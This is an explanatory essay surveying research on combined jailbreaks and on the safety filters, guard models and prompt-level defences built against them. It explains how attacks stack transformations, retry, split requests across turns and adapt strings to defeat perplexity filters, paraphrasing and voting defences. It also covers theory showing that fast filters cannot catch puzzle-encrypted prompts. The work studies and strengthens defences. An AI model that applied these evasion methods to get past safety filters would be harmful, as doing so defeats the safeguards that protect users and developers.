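# Combined jailbreaks and the design of safety filters and prompt-level defences

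## Jailbreaks, safety filters and the ways attacks are combined

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developers trained or configured it to refuse. Models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn in two broad stages. They first learn to predict text from a vast collection that includes plenty of material nobody would want a chatbot to repeat. Developers then train them to follow instructions and to refuse requests for things like malware or help with a crime. This second stage does not reliably remove what the model learned in the first. A jailbreak works by making a request in a way that the refusal training did not cover, or in a way that outweighs that training.

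Because jailbreaks keep turning up, developers also place defences around the model. A safety filter is a component outside the model's own training that screens inputs or outputs. Researchers often build and test these defences against one kind of disguise at a time, but attackers can combine several. A filter that stops translated requests and requests framed as fiction may not stop a translated request framed as fiction. A filter broad enough to catch such combinations may also refuse more harmless requests from ordinary users, add delay, use more computing power and retain more of people's conversations.

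### One harmless request and four defences

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) studies defences without using dangerous material. Its rule is that an answer is unsafe only if it contains the word "purple". An unprotected model breaks this rule when asked what colour red and blue make.

One defence is to train the model itself to avoid the word "purple". Kim and colleagues trained three small open models to prefer answers without it. With the better of two training methods, all three avoided the word on every test question; one replied that red and blue make a colour "intermediate between the two". The researchers then used a program to search for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that pushes the model towards starting its answer with "Purple". With such a string added to the end of the question, the trained models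 avoided the word at most 3.5 per cent of the time. Further training on examples of these strings raised the figure to 100 per cent against new strings, but it fell to between 0 and 8.7 per cent when the researchers repeated the search on the retrained models. This repeated search is an adaptive attack, one that changes in response to how the defence behaves. The test was harsh because the attackers could inspect the models' weights, which customers of a commercial service cannot do.

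An input guard screens the user's message before it reaches the model. Many input guards are guard models, which are language models or classifiers trained to label messages as harmful or harmless. Llama Guard, a tuned version of Meta's Llama, is a well-known example. The question about red and blue is hard for such a guard to judge because it doesn't contain the forbidden word, so the guard has to predict from the question what the answer will contain.

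A defender can also rewrite the message before the model receives it. This is a prompt-level defence, meaning one that inspects, rewrites or adds instructions to the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. Kim and colleagues had a second model paraphrase each question, expecting the paraphrase to drop the gibberish. It did, and protection rose to nearly 100 per cent, but the defence failed once the attackers took the paraphrasing into account.

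An output guard checks the model's answer before the user gets it. For the purple rule, a few lines of code that search for the word are enough, and output filtering was the only defence in the study that attacks did not defeat. It worked because the rule is exact, but nobody has an exact rule for harm. Even the purple rule would fail if its real purpose were to keep the colour secret, because an answer that spells the word backwards would pass the check and still reveal the colour. Kim and colleagues therefore separate the definition of an unsafe answer from its enforcement, and they found the definitions in real safety benchmarks badly flawed.

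A survey of filters by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, adds a position between input and output, where a filter monitors the model's internal signals while it computes a reply. Filters are still usually divided into before, during and after, and *HE-Guardrail* (2026) adopts this division. Filters placed after the model often use more than the answer. Those that judge the request and the answer together are called exchange classifiers. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes such filters and gives a case in which a guard model passed a request by itself but flagged it when the answer was included.

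Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the filter returns "allow" and the model still produces an answer that meets the harmful goal. A disguise that helps with one condition may be useless for the other. For example, gibberish that gets a harmful answer from the model can be unusual enough for an input guard to flag. Attackers therefore have an obvious reason to combine techniques.

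### Counting successes and mistakes

Suppose a tester takes 100 harmful requests, disguises them all in the same way, sends each once, and gets 12 harmful answers. The attack success rate is 12 per cent with one attempt per request. The tester then sends 1,000 harmless requests and the filter blocks 20 of them, a false positive rate of 2 per cent.

A filter with a false positive rate of two per cent would wrongly refuse roughly 20,000 innocent questions a day on a service that handles a million messages daily. If 100 of those messages were attacks of this kind, the filter would stop 88 of them. Wrongful refusals are the main drawback of wide filters, so an attack success rate reported without the false positive rate is little help in judging whether anyone could use the filter.

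An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts are allowed per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that if a request counts as a success when any attempt works, more attempts raise the rate without any improvement in the attack. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A one per cent chance per try becomes 98 per cent over 392 tries. The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which one method had 392 samples per request and its rival had one, so their reported rates of 89 and 31 per cent do not measure the same thing.

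The formula holds for each request separately. An average success rate of one per cent could mean that every request has a one per cent chance, or that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, in which case repetition gains nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of sampling in their own runs on two small Llama 2 models. As randomness increased, the average success of a single try stayed near 20 per cent over most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose, because more requests moved from a practically zero chance to a small one.

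They also sent 160 undisguised requests to the smaller model, up to 50 times each with high randomness, with a success rate of 83 per cent. An earlier study had reported 31 per cent for the same model and requests with one try each. Neither figure is an accurate measure of danger. Of the ten "harmful" requests about political activities in that set, the researchers judged that only one would clearly violate the developer's policy if answered. A person, or more often another model, also has to decide whether each answer counts as harmful. In one worked example from the paper, two systems that both actually fail half the time are scored at 46 and 60 per cent because the judge makes different errors on each.

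### Form and framing

A transformation, which some papers call a mutator or a primitive, is a way of rewriting a request. Some transformations change the form of the text but not what it asks for, such as translation, encoding, deliberate misspelling and splitting a word into pieces. Others keep the wording readable but change the framing, for example by placing the request inside a story, claiming it is for research, or assigning the model a character to play.

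When an attack changes the form of a request, a filter has to recover what the text says. A change of framing leaves the text readable, but the filter has to judge whether the story is genuine or a pretext. Novelists and security researchers send such messages honestly every day, so a strict filter will probably make many of its mistakes on them.

The distinction roughly matches the account of safety training that most later work starts from. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalization". Competing objectives arise because a model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these against each other so that the model is more likely to comply than refuse. Framing mostly works this way, as do instructions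 about the manner of the reply. Mismatched generalization occurs because the initial training covers far more kinds of text than the safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs well enough to act on them without having learned to refuse them. Changes of form mostly exploit that gap.

Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms need to be about as capable as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot decode an encoding will pass a message that the model can decode. They called this safety-capability parity, an argument that has held up. In their tests, the weakest of three models was immune to some encoded requests only because it could not follow them. A stronger model from the same developer could follow them, which made it vulnerable.

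Defences have tended to specialise in either odd strings of text or malicious meaning. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) sorted 12 defences into these two groups and observed that those acting before the model answers often target a specific attack and generalise poorly. Each group addresses only one feature of a prompt that has both.

### Three ways to combine

A combined attack uses two or more transformations together, or uses one with repeated attempts or over several turns of conversation. Papers also call such attacks compositional, composite or chained, and these terms refer to at least three different things.

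The most literal form of combined attack applies several transformations to one prompt, for instance by rewording a request, setting it in a story and then translating it. Order can matter, since translating a story gives a different text from telling a story about a translation. Twenty transformations make 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples, too many for a developer to write a rule for each.

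Repetition is a cruder method. The attacker applies a transformation, perhaps with a small random change each time, and keeps sending the result until something gets through. The chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds grows with *k*, so a filter that stops 99 per cent of messages may be weak protection for a service that allows unlimited retries. But a long run of blocked messages from one account is a warning sign, which a filter misses if it assesses each message in isolation.

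The last form spreads the task over stages or turns. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that break a harmful question into less harmful ones, and others that begin with an innocent topic and gradually steer the conversation away from it. Under the purple rule, a user could ask for the first half of the word in one message and the second half in the next. Neither answer contains "purple", so an output guard that checks each answer separately would pass both. Wang and colleagues distinguish filters that examine individual words or word fragments, whole messages, or the entire conversation. Only the last kind can check all the pieces together.

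### When the mixture is more than its parts

None of this yet shows that combining disguises works better than trying them separately. Suppose one disguise works on 10 of 100 requests and another on 20. An attacker who tries each separately succeeds on between 20 and 30 requests, depending on how much the two sets overlap. If a prompt that uses both works on 45, at least 15 of those are requests that neither disguise got through alone. If it works on only 5, the disguises interfere with each other, perhaps because the model can no longer interpret the request. If it works on 25, the benefit is unclear, because the combination beats each disguise alone but two separate tries might have done as well. The interaction effect is the difference between the combination's success rate and the rate expected from its parts, so its size depends on how a researcher chooses to define the expected rate.

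In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the first strong hint of such effects when they tried 30 methods on requests that developers had used to test their own models. Single techniques worked on some of the requests and the best combinations worked on most of them, so the researchers suggested that combinations "may be the most difficult to defend against".

Their published rates only partly support that. On OpenAI's GPT-4, one combination of three techniques succeeded on 56 per cent of 32 requests, against 22, 25 and 34 per cent for its parts. That is well above the best part, but trying the three separately could have reached up to 81 per cent, so the combination may have worked only on requests where at least one part also did. On Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the same combination reached 66 per cent and its parts 0, 16 and 38 per cent. Those add up to only 54, so the combination must have worked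 on at least four requests where every part had failed. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is thin, because it rests on four requests to a model from 2023.

A defence that targets one type of attack may leave a model open to others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the set, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but for each of the 32 requests at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

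Later researchers noticed that many jailbreaks with a single name were already mixtures. Wei and colleagues had said this about a prompt that was popular on a sharing site at the time. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) made such mixtures a category in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They added a third failure to the two from 2023, lack of robustness, where a small change to the text that would not mislead a person changes the model's behaviour. They also sorted ten published methods that exploit more than one weakness. Eight exploit two, two exploit all three, and every possible pairing occurs. Their "mixed attacks" are a narrower class than combined attacks, because two transformations aimed at the same weakness would not qualify.

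Peláez-González and colleagues call mixed attacks the most persistent threat and ask for defences that account for how the weaknesses interact. Their taxonomy supports the claim that mixed attacks are common, but not that they are the most persistent threat, because classifying methods does not measure how well defences work against them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) suggests that techniques a model resists individually may succeed together because the combination is less like anything in its safety training. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that a request under three layers of disguise looks so strange that a filter can detect it more easily.

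Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the general case most directly in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, arguing that defences must account for how attack strategies interact instead of treating each one in isolation. This is good advice only if combined attacks get past defences that stop their parts, and do so often enough to justify the extra refusals and expense. Defenders also need a practical way to follow it, because they cannot test every combination.

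## What each prompt-level defence looks for, and what it assumes

Bugnot and colleagues call for defences that account for combined attacks. They argue that perplexity filters, retokenisation and random perturbation mostly target an anomaly in a single prompt, and may not be enough when each part of a combined attack looks innocuous by itself. This is a prediction, because they ran none of these defences when they attacked the models. Whether it holds depends on what each defence detects and what its designers assumed about attacks.

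### Perplexity filters

Many early defences responded to GCG, a 2023 program that searches for the sort of gibberish string that defeated the purple models. A perplexity filter looks for the gibberish. Language models assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and gibberish tokens get very low probabilities. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the filter calculates

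log perplexity = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

and blocks the prompt if the result is above a threshold.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a harmless example using perplexity scores from the small model GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. A filter that blocks text with a perplexity above 1,000 would pass the first two sentences, which have opposite meanings, and block the one with the typo.

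Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a standard collection of undisguised harmful requests, so that the filter would pass all of them and leave the model to refuse them. The filter caught at least 99 per cent of GCG prompts on five small open models. It also flagged about 6 per cent of ordinary instructions, or 9 per cent when it scored the text in windows of ten tokens. Windows help because ten tokens of gibberish barely change the average of a 200-token prompt but can fill a whole window. Jain and colleagues thought blocking so many ordinary users would be untenable and suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks.

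They also found that the search struggled to produce strings that were both fluent and effective, which made the filter look hard to evade. In 2024, however, Kim and colleagues adapted their search to the filter and got strings with a perplexity well below that of natural prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a related problem, instructions that attackers hide in material such as emails, and reports that the filter worked extremely well against unreadable text but poorly against readable attacks.

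The filter relies on attacks containing unusual text. A fictional framing alone violates that assumption because the prompt is fluent from the start. A second transformation helps an attack get past the filter when the first makes the text odd and the second makes it look ordinary again.

### Normalising and decoding

Normalisation converts variants of a text into one standard form before any other check. It typically replaces special versions of letters, such as full-width ones, with plain equivalents, changes capitals to lower case, and collapses runs of spaces. A decoder turns text in a known encoding, such as Base64, back into readable text. Neither normalisation nor decoding detects harm, and both assume that the defender knows which change the attacker made and can reverse it.

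Even simple noise can violate this assumption. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, built a normaliser from the three steps above to make randomly garbled versions of a request identical again, but no two versions matched afterwards. This is probably because a fixed rule can undo random capitals but can't put shuffled letters back in order.

If a prompt has been encoded twice, a decoder that removes one layer and stops leaves the other in place. Running the decoder repeatedly helps only with encodings it supports, and a capable model may work out one it doesn't. Wei and colleagues warned about this mismatch. Decoding also leaves the prompt's framing unchanged.

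### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Paraphrasing can remove a disguise without the defender having to identify it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword each prompt and sent only the new version to the protected model. On Vicuna, a small open model, this cut GCG's success rate from 79 to 5 per cent, the same rate as for undisguised harmful requests. On Alpaca, which refused almost nothing, the rate fell only from 96 to 88 per cent, against 95 per cent for undisguised requests. Paraphrasing had removed the disguise but left the harmful request, so the protection was roughly as good as the model's own refusals. Alpaca's rate fell slightly below the undisguised rate because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request. Rewording harmless instructions reduced the quality of the answers by roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

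The paraphrasing defence assumes that a jailbreak's disguise is in its wording, so a faithful paraphrase will remove the disguise and keep the harmful meaning. But framing is part of the meaning, so a faithful paraphrase of a request inside a story keeps the story too. If a prompt combines gibberish with a story, paraphrasing removes the gibberish, and the outcome depends on whether the story alone is enough to jailbreak the model.

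Retokenisation keeps the words unchanged but splits them into smaller tokens, for example "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". It assumes that an attack depends on a particular sequence of tokens. When Jain and colleagues randomly disabled 40 per cent of the rules for joining tokens, GCG's success rate fell from 79 to 52 per cent on Vicuna but rose from 70 to 78 per cent on Falcon. The success rate of undisguised harmful requests on Vicuna also rose, from 6 to 11 per cent. Jain and colleagues suspected that models had learned to refuse harmful requests only when the text was split in the usual way. The defence was therefore acting as a weak jailbreak, and a user who adds a second transformation may benefit from the defender's.

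### Random changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that GCG strings are brittle. Changing 10 per cent of the characters in a string could reduce its success rate to below 1 per cent. SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes *q* per cent of the characters in each, and gets the model's answer to every copy. A judge scores each answer *J* as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The vote is

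*V* = 1 if (*J*₁ + … + *J*ₙ)/*N* > γ, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum covers all *N* answers and γ is normally one half. The user receives a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the vote.

Suppose five copies get the scores 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The average is 0.4, so *V* is 0 and the user gets one of the three harmless answers. Voting improves on a single altered copy only if the random changes break the attack more than half the time. If they break it in 80 per cent of copies, independently of each other, at least three of the five copies will be harmless 94 per cent of the time. If they break it in only 20 per cent of copies, that figure falls to 6 per cent, whereas a single altered copy would be harmless 20 per cent of the time.

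Robey and colleagues' mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack string is "*k*-unstable", meaning that it fails exactly when at least *k* of its characters change. This is a reasonable approximation for gibberish but not for a readable story, which still works with a few typos. With more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98 per cent to under 1 per cent. Against PAIR, which uses another model to refine fluent prompts, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. A combined attack that depends on its gibberish fails when the gibberish does, but if the readable part is enough on its own, the vote offers little protection.

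A successor, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), kept the vote but replaced the typos with rewrites that preserve meaning. It assumes that an attack depends on its exact wording rather than its exact characters, so it has the same difficulty with framing as paraphrasing does.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the original SmoothLLM on a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. The defence stopped nearly every attack, but it also refused 96 per cent of harmless requests and took about 14 times as long as the unprotected model. Robey and colleagues had reported much smaller losses. With 20 copies, for example, Vicuna's score on a common-sense test fell from 77 to 72 per cent. Differences in settings or implementation probably explain much of the gap, so the newer test isn't good evidence of how well the method blocks attacks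 or how often it refuses harmless requests.

### Safety reminders

A safety reminder surrounds the user's message with instructions to answer responsibly. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) traces the technique to work in 2023 by Xie and colleagues, who designed it for role-play jailbreaks. The reminder is meant to give safety more weight when a prompt sets a model's objectives against each other. It doesn't detect anything itself, and it assumes that the model can recognise the harm once reminded.

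Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, tested a reminder on three small open models against seven attack methods. The reminder cut the average success rate from 57–74 per cent to 25–50 per cent across the models, but the attack that recast the request as code to complete still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on all three. Telling a model to prioritise safety achieves little if it does not recognise that the task is harmful. A combined attack can therefore use framing to compete with the reminder and a change of form to hide that the request is harmful. Kim and colleagues found another weakness in 2024. When they repeated their string search with a safety instruction in place, the instruction gave almost no protection.

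A newer version makes the reminder specific to the message. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to assess each prompt, and the system then either blocks the prompt or places a short risk report in front of it for the protected model to read. The protected model no longer has to detect the danger unaided, but the reminder now depends on the assessment being accurate.

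### Self-checks

Models often recognise a jailbreak when asked to assess it but still comply when they receive it as an ordinary message. Ding and colleagues found that one Qwen model correctly identified 84 per cent of a set of disguised requests as harmful but resisted only 8 per cent of them. Their defence, SAGE, tries to close this gap by having the model judge its input before answering.

SAGE adds instructions to the user's message and sends both to the model in a single call. The model first checks whether the content is harmful, however it is presented, and then whether an innocent-looking task has harmful content embedded in it. If either check finds harm, the model should refuse and explain why; otherwise it should answer normally. On the same seven attack methods, the attacks' average success rate was between 1 and 5 per cent, although this measure counts any answer without a standard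 refusal phrase as a success. Answer quality fell slightly, from 4.6–4.7 to about 4.4 on a five-point scale.

Checking both content and task structure is a sensible response to combined attacks. But SAGE assumes that the model can recognise the request through every layer at the time of the check, and that it will act on its verdict. The first assumption could fail if a second transformation keeps the request unclear until the model works through the task. The second can fail because the verdict is part of a randomly sampled answer and can change between attempts; Zhang and colleagues found that repeated attempts exploited this.

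### Guard models

A separate guard model only has to judge the message, not answer the user. In the simpler version of Xu and colleagues' system, the guard reads the prompt once and writes a short assessment, such as "Safety: Unsafe; Category: Violence". A small program turns this into a label, which the system uses to block or pass the prompt. The guard relies on patterns of meaning learned from labelled examples.

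The designers of a trained guard model assume that new attacks will resemble its training examples closely enough, and that the guard can understand whatever the protected model can. A second transformation can make a prompt less like the training examples or hide its meaning from a smaller guard. Xu and colleagues add that simple filters may miss harmful intent when a long prompt spreads it across many harmless-looking details.

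The results below are based on one finished attack prompt per request. The models and attacks differ between rows, so the table does not rank the defences. The 23.7 per cent baseline in Yin and colleagues' tests is an average over nine sets of attacks.

| Defence | Test | Attack success, per cent | Effect on harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Jain and colleagues, GCG, five models | 0 to 1 of prompts passed the filter | 6 per cent flagged; 9 with windows |
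| Paraphrasing | Jain and colleagues, GCG, Vicuna | 79 → 5 | About 10 per cent lower answer quality |
| Retokenisation | Jain and colleagues, GCG, Vicuna | 79 → 52 | Win rate in a quality comparison 54 → 48 per cent |
| SmoothLLM | Robey and colleagues, GCG, Vicuna | 98 → under 1 | Common-sense accuracy 77 → 72 per cent |
| SmoothLLM | Yin and colleagues, nine attack sets | 23.7 → 0.4 | 96 per cent refused |
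| Safety reminder, two versions | Yin and colleagues, nine attack sets | 23.7 → 11.4 and 9.7 | 2.8 and 1.1 per cent refused |
| SAGE | Ding and colleagues, seven attacks, three models | 57–74 → 1–5 | Quality 4.6–4.7 → 4.4 out of 5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Yin and colleagues, nine attack sets | 23.7 → 8.8 | 5.3 per cent refused |

Yin and colleagues' results for older guard models also call for caution. They report that Llama Guard 3 refused 83 per cent of the everyday instructions in one harmless set, yet one class of optimised attack still succeeded 36 per cent of the time. A guard with these results barely separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so a faulty set-up seems at least as likely as a faulty guard.

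### Do innocuous parts defeat a filter?

Bugnot and colleagues are right that a perplexity filter fails when every part of an attack looks ordinary, but a single fluent framing is enough to get past it, without combining techniques. Combining them makes a difference when a defence stops one part and the rest still works, as when paraphrasing removes gibberish from a story that was persuasive without it. If the attack needs both parts, breaking either one stops it. Defences that disrupt the prompt can therefore work better against some combinations than against a single framing that is hard to disrupt.

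The argument is less convincing for guard models, because they classify the whole prompt. A request for malware is still harmful when it is encoded in Base64 and placed inside a story, even though Base64 and fiction are harmless by themselves, and a guard that can decode the request may detect it. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) offers some support, although its evidence comes from filtering answers, which an input guard does not see. Llama Guard 3 blocked between 52 and 56 per cent of answers whether the attack text in the prompt was fluent or gibberish.

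Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when choosing a judge for their experiments. They rejected guard models partly because these flagged encoded exchanges that repeated a harmful intention but contained no harmful help. So guards can sometimes recognise the meaning of encoded text, but this can cause false positives. The guards' labels also differed from the chosen judge's by up to 40 percentage points in both directions. Whether a guard recognises a particular combination as harmful depends on its training and ability, so it can't be predicted only from how innocent each part looks.

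### Checking structure and meaning separately

Yin and colleagues designed DoubtProbe for attacks that rearrange a harmful request without removing its content. To check structure, one branch has a model break the message into a structured list of its parts, then uses a second call to reconstruct the request from that list alone. A third call compares the original, the list and the reconstruction, and the branch flags the message if important content has disappeared or become vague. For example, a request scattered through a program might be reconstructed as a generic request to complete some code. The other branch evaluates the meaning of the original message directly. The system blocks the message if either branch flags it.

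Yin and colleagues support the structural check with a short proof. If two requests produce the same list but differ in some harmful detail, no reconstruction from the list can reliably preserve that detail for both. The same is true of any summary that leaves things out. The proof does not show that disguised requests lose more detail than complicated honest ones, which only testing can establish.

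In tests on Qwen2.5-72B, again with one prompt per request, the average attack success rate fell from 23.7 to 3.3 per cent. Running each branch alone shows where the improvement came from.

| Version | Role-play prompts shared by users | Fluent prompts refined by a model | Requests recast as code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.8 | 45.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Structure only | 42.3 | 34.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
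| Meaning only | 32.6 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Both | 24.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The structural branch caught almost all the code-like requests but almost none of the role-play, while the meaning branch did much better on fluent prompts. This is good evidence that the two checks detect different things. The full system's role-play result is hard to explain. With the meaning branch alone, 32.6 per cent of role-play attacks succeeded. The structural branch alone reduced success by only half a percentage point, so adding it should have lowered the rate to about 32.1 per cent at best, if answers and verdicts stayed the same. The full system's reported rate was 24.9 per cent, which suggests that answers and verdicts varied between runs, and part of the apparent gain may be chance.

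The target model writes its answer while the checks run, and the system withholds the answer until the checks finish. Yin and colleagues measured an added delay of about 5 per cent, but on only five harmless and five harmful prompts. Every message also needs four extra calls to a large model, so the delay understates the expense. When Yin and colleagues replaced Qwen with Llama-3.1-70B, the average attack success rate fell from 38.7 to 4.4 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose to 4.6 per cent.

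Most of these tests used prompts prepared in advance. Yin and colleagues also ran three automated adaptive attackers, which succeeded on 4, 10 and 22 of 100 harmful requests, so the low average success rates for prepared prompts don't fully carry over to adaptive attacks.

The tests covered only text that users type directly, not images, retrieved documents or systems that use tools. Yin and colleagues also tested the attack families separately, not in combination. A role-play frame around a code-like request might trigger both branches, because each disguise leaves its own traces. Or it might evade both, if the frame makes the code look legitimate to the meaning branch and the structural branch reconstructs the code well enough to let it pass.

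## What theory says about filters and combined attacks

Yin and colleagues tested each family of attacks separately. No list of known attacks could cover all their combinations. Twelve transformations make 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs and 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ordered triples. Some of these are useless, since Bugnot and colleagues found that the two transformations in some pairs almost never both survived in the finished prompt. But a thirteenth transformation would add 24 pairs and 396 triples.

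A filter doesn't need such a list if it can recognise what the combinations have in common. No matter how an attacker disguises a request for malware, the prompt still has to convey that request to the model, and a successful attack must put malware in the answer.

Filtering is difficult because content only has to be clear to the model and the user, not to the filter. *LLM Censorship* (2023) makes this point about a model's answers. A reversible transformation, such as a cipher that the user can undo, changes the characters of a text but preserves its meaning, so a filter that works on meaning has to understand every form that both the model and the user can understand. Developers can add more filters in case one fails or try to build one that is good enough by itself, and there are theoretical results on both approaches.

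### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and every attack has to pass both. If their misses are independent, the second filter misses 10 per cent of the attacks that passed the first, so 1 per cent get through. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 10 per cent get through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula:

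joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With both miss rates at 10 per cent, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Attacks that both filters miss, per 1,000 | Attacks the second filter catches, of the 100 that pass the first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
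| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 halves what the second filter contributes. A negative correlation is better than independence, because each filter then tends to catch what the other misses. DoubtProbe's two branches, which check structure and meaning, are an attempt at this.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the multiplication to any number of layers, provided they fail independently. Three filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss 0.1 per cent if they failed independently, but 10 per cent if they all missed the same attacks.

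Independence has the opposite effect on harmless requests, because either filter can block a request on its own. If two filters each wrongly block 2 per cent of harmless requests, together they will block 3.96 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but only 2 per cent if they make the same mistakes. Filters that differ enough to catch attacks the other misses may therefore refuse more requests from ordinary users.

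The formula applies only when both filters are tested on the same prompt. Researchers often attack each defence separately with prompts tailored to it, and those results cannot be used in the formula, as Alotaibi and Ahmed explain. For example, a guard model may still flag a prompt that is fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter. The formula also does not predict how well an attacker will do against the assembled system, where one prompt has to pass every filter and an early layer may rewrite it before it reaches a later one. An obvious tactic against such a system is to combine transformations, each aimed at a different filter.

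### Why filters miss the same attacks

Two filters can have correlated misses without any connection between them. Suppose 800 of 1,000 attacks are easy and both filters catch them all. The other 200 are hard, and each filter misses half of them at random. Each filter's overall miss rate is 10 per cent, but both miss the same 50 attacks, five times the 10 that multiplying their miss rates would predict. A second transformation could make an attack hard for both filters.

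Training on similar data adds to the problem. If two guard models are trained on the same public collections of jailbreaks, a combination missing from those collections is new to both. Using different development teams may not help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

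Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one large benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. More accurate models and models with shared characteristics agreed more often in their errors. The results come from benchmark questions rather than jailbreaks, but they suggest that improving two guard models will not necessarily make their errors more independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides closer evidence. Two language models screening the actions of AI agents both missed 5.2 per cent of the actions they should have blocked, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors had been independent.

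Safety engineers often combine several imperfect protections. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear power and relates it to the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. In an attack, unlike an accident, someone is searching for aligned holes. If 1 per cent of attacks get past both filters, someone who tries fresh attacks at random needs 100 attempts on average to succeed, and if 10 per cent do, the average is ten. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it on other requests, so the miss rate over the original sample no longer describes the risk.

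The attacker may not need to practise on the real filters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also describes research in which attacks optimised against one model worked against others to the extent that the models shared structure. A public guard model can therefore help an attacker prepare for a private one built in a similar way.

### A filter with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that a fast filter cannot always protect an untrusted model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model that gives harmful answers to adversarial prompts that take about as much compute to generate as the innocent ones. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If such a filter blocked 90 per cent of the adversarial prompts, it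 would also block about 90 per cent of the innocent ones.

The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker picks two secret prime numbers and multiplies them to get *n*. The solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. As far as cryptographers know, anyone without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help.

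The puzzle's maker can skip the repeated squaring because they know the primes that multiply to give *n*. With primes 7 and 11, for example, *n* is 77, and squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 16. The maker can instead divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes far too large for anyone to work out from *n*.

In Ball and colleagues' proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the puzzle's solution can decrypt it. To disguise the result, the attacker uses a program that writes innocent prompts, choosing the words with random numbers. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which also look random, so the prompt reads like any other from the program. The model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without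 time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an ordinary one. If it could, it could also distinguish the encrypted text from random numbers, which the assumption about puzzles rules out.

The theorem therefore assumes that the puzzle has no shortcut for outsiders, that innocent prompts are varied, and that the filter has much less computing time than the model. It also concerns a model that Ball and colleagues designed to find and obey hidden requests, and they accept that its behaviour may be "contrived". They reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars through Ethereum contracts. This is a reason to take the result seriously, but not an estimate of how likely such an attack is. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) has since applied the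 idea of a computing gap to deployed filters.

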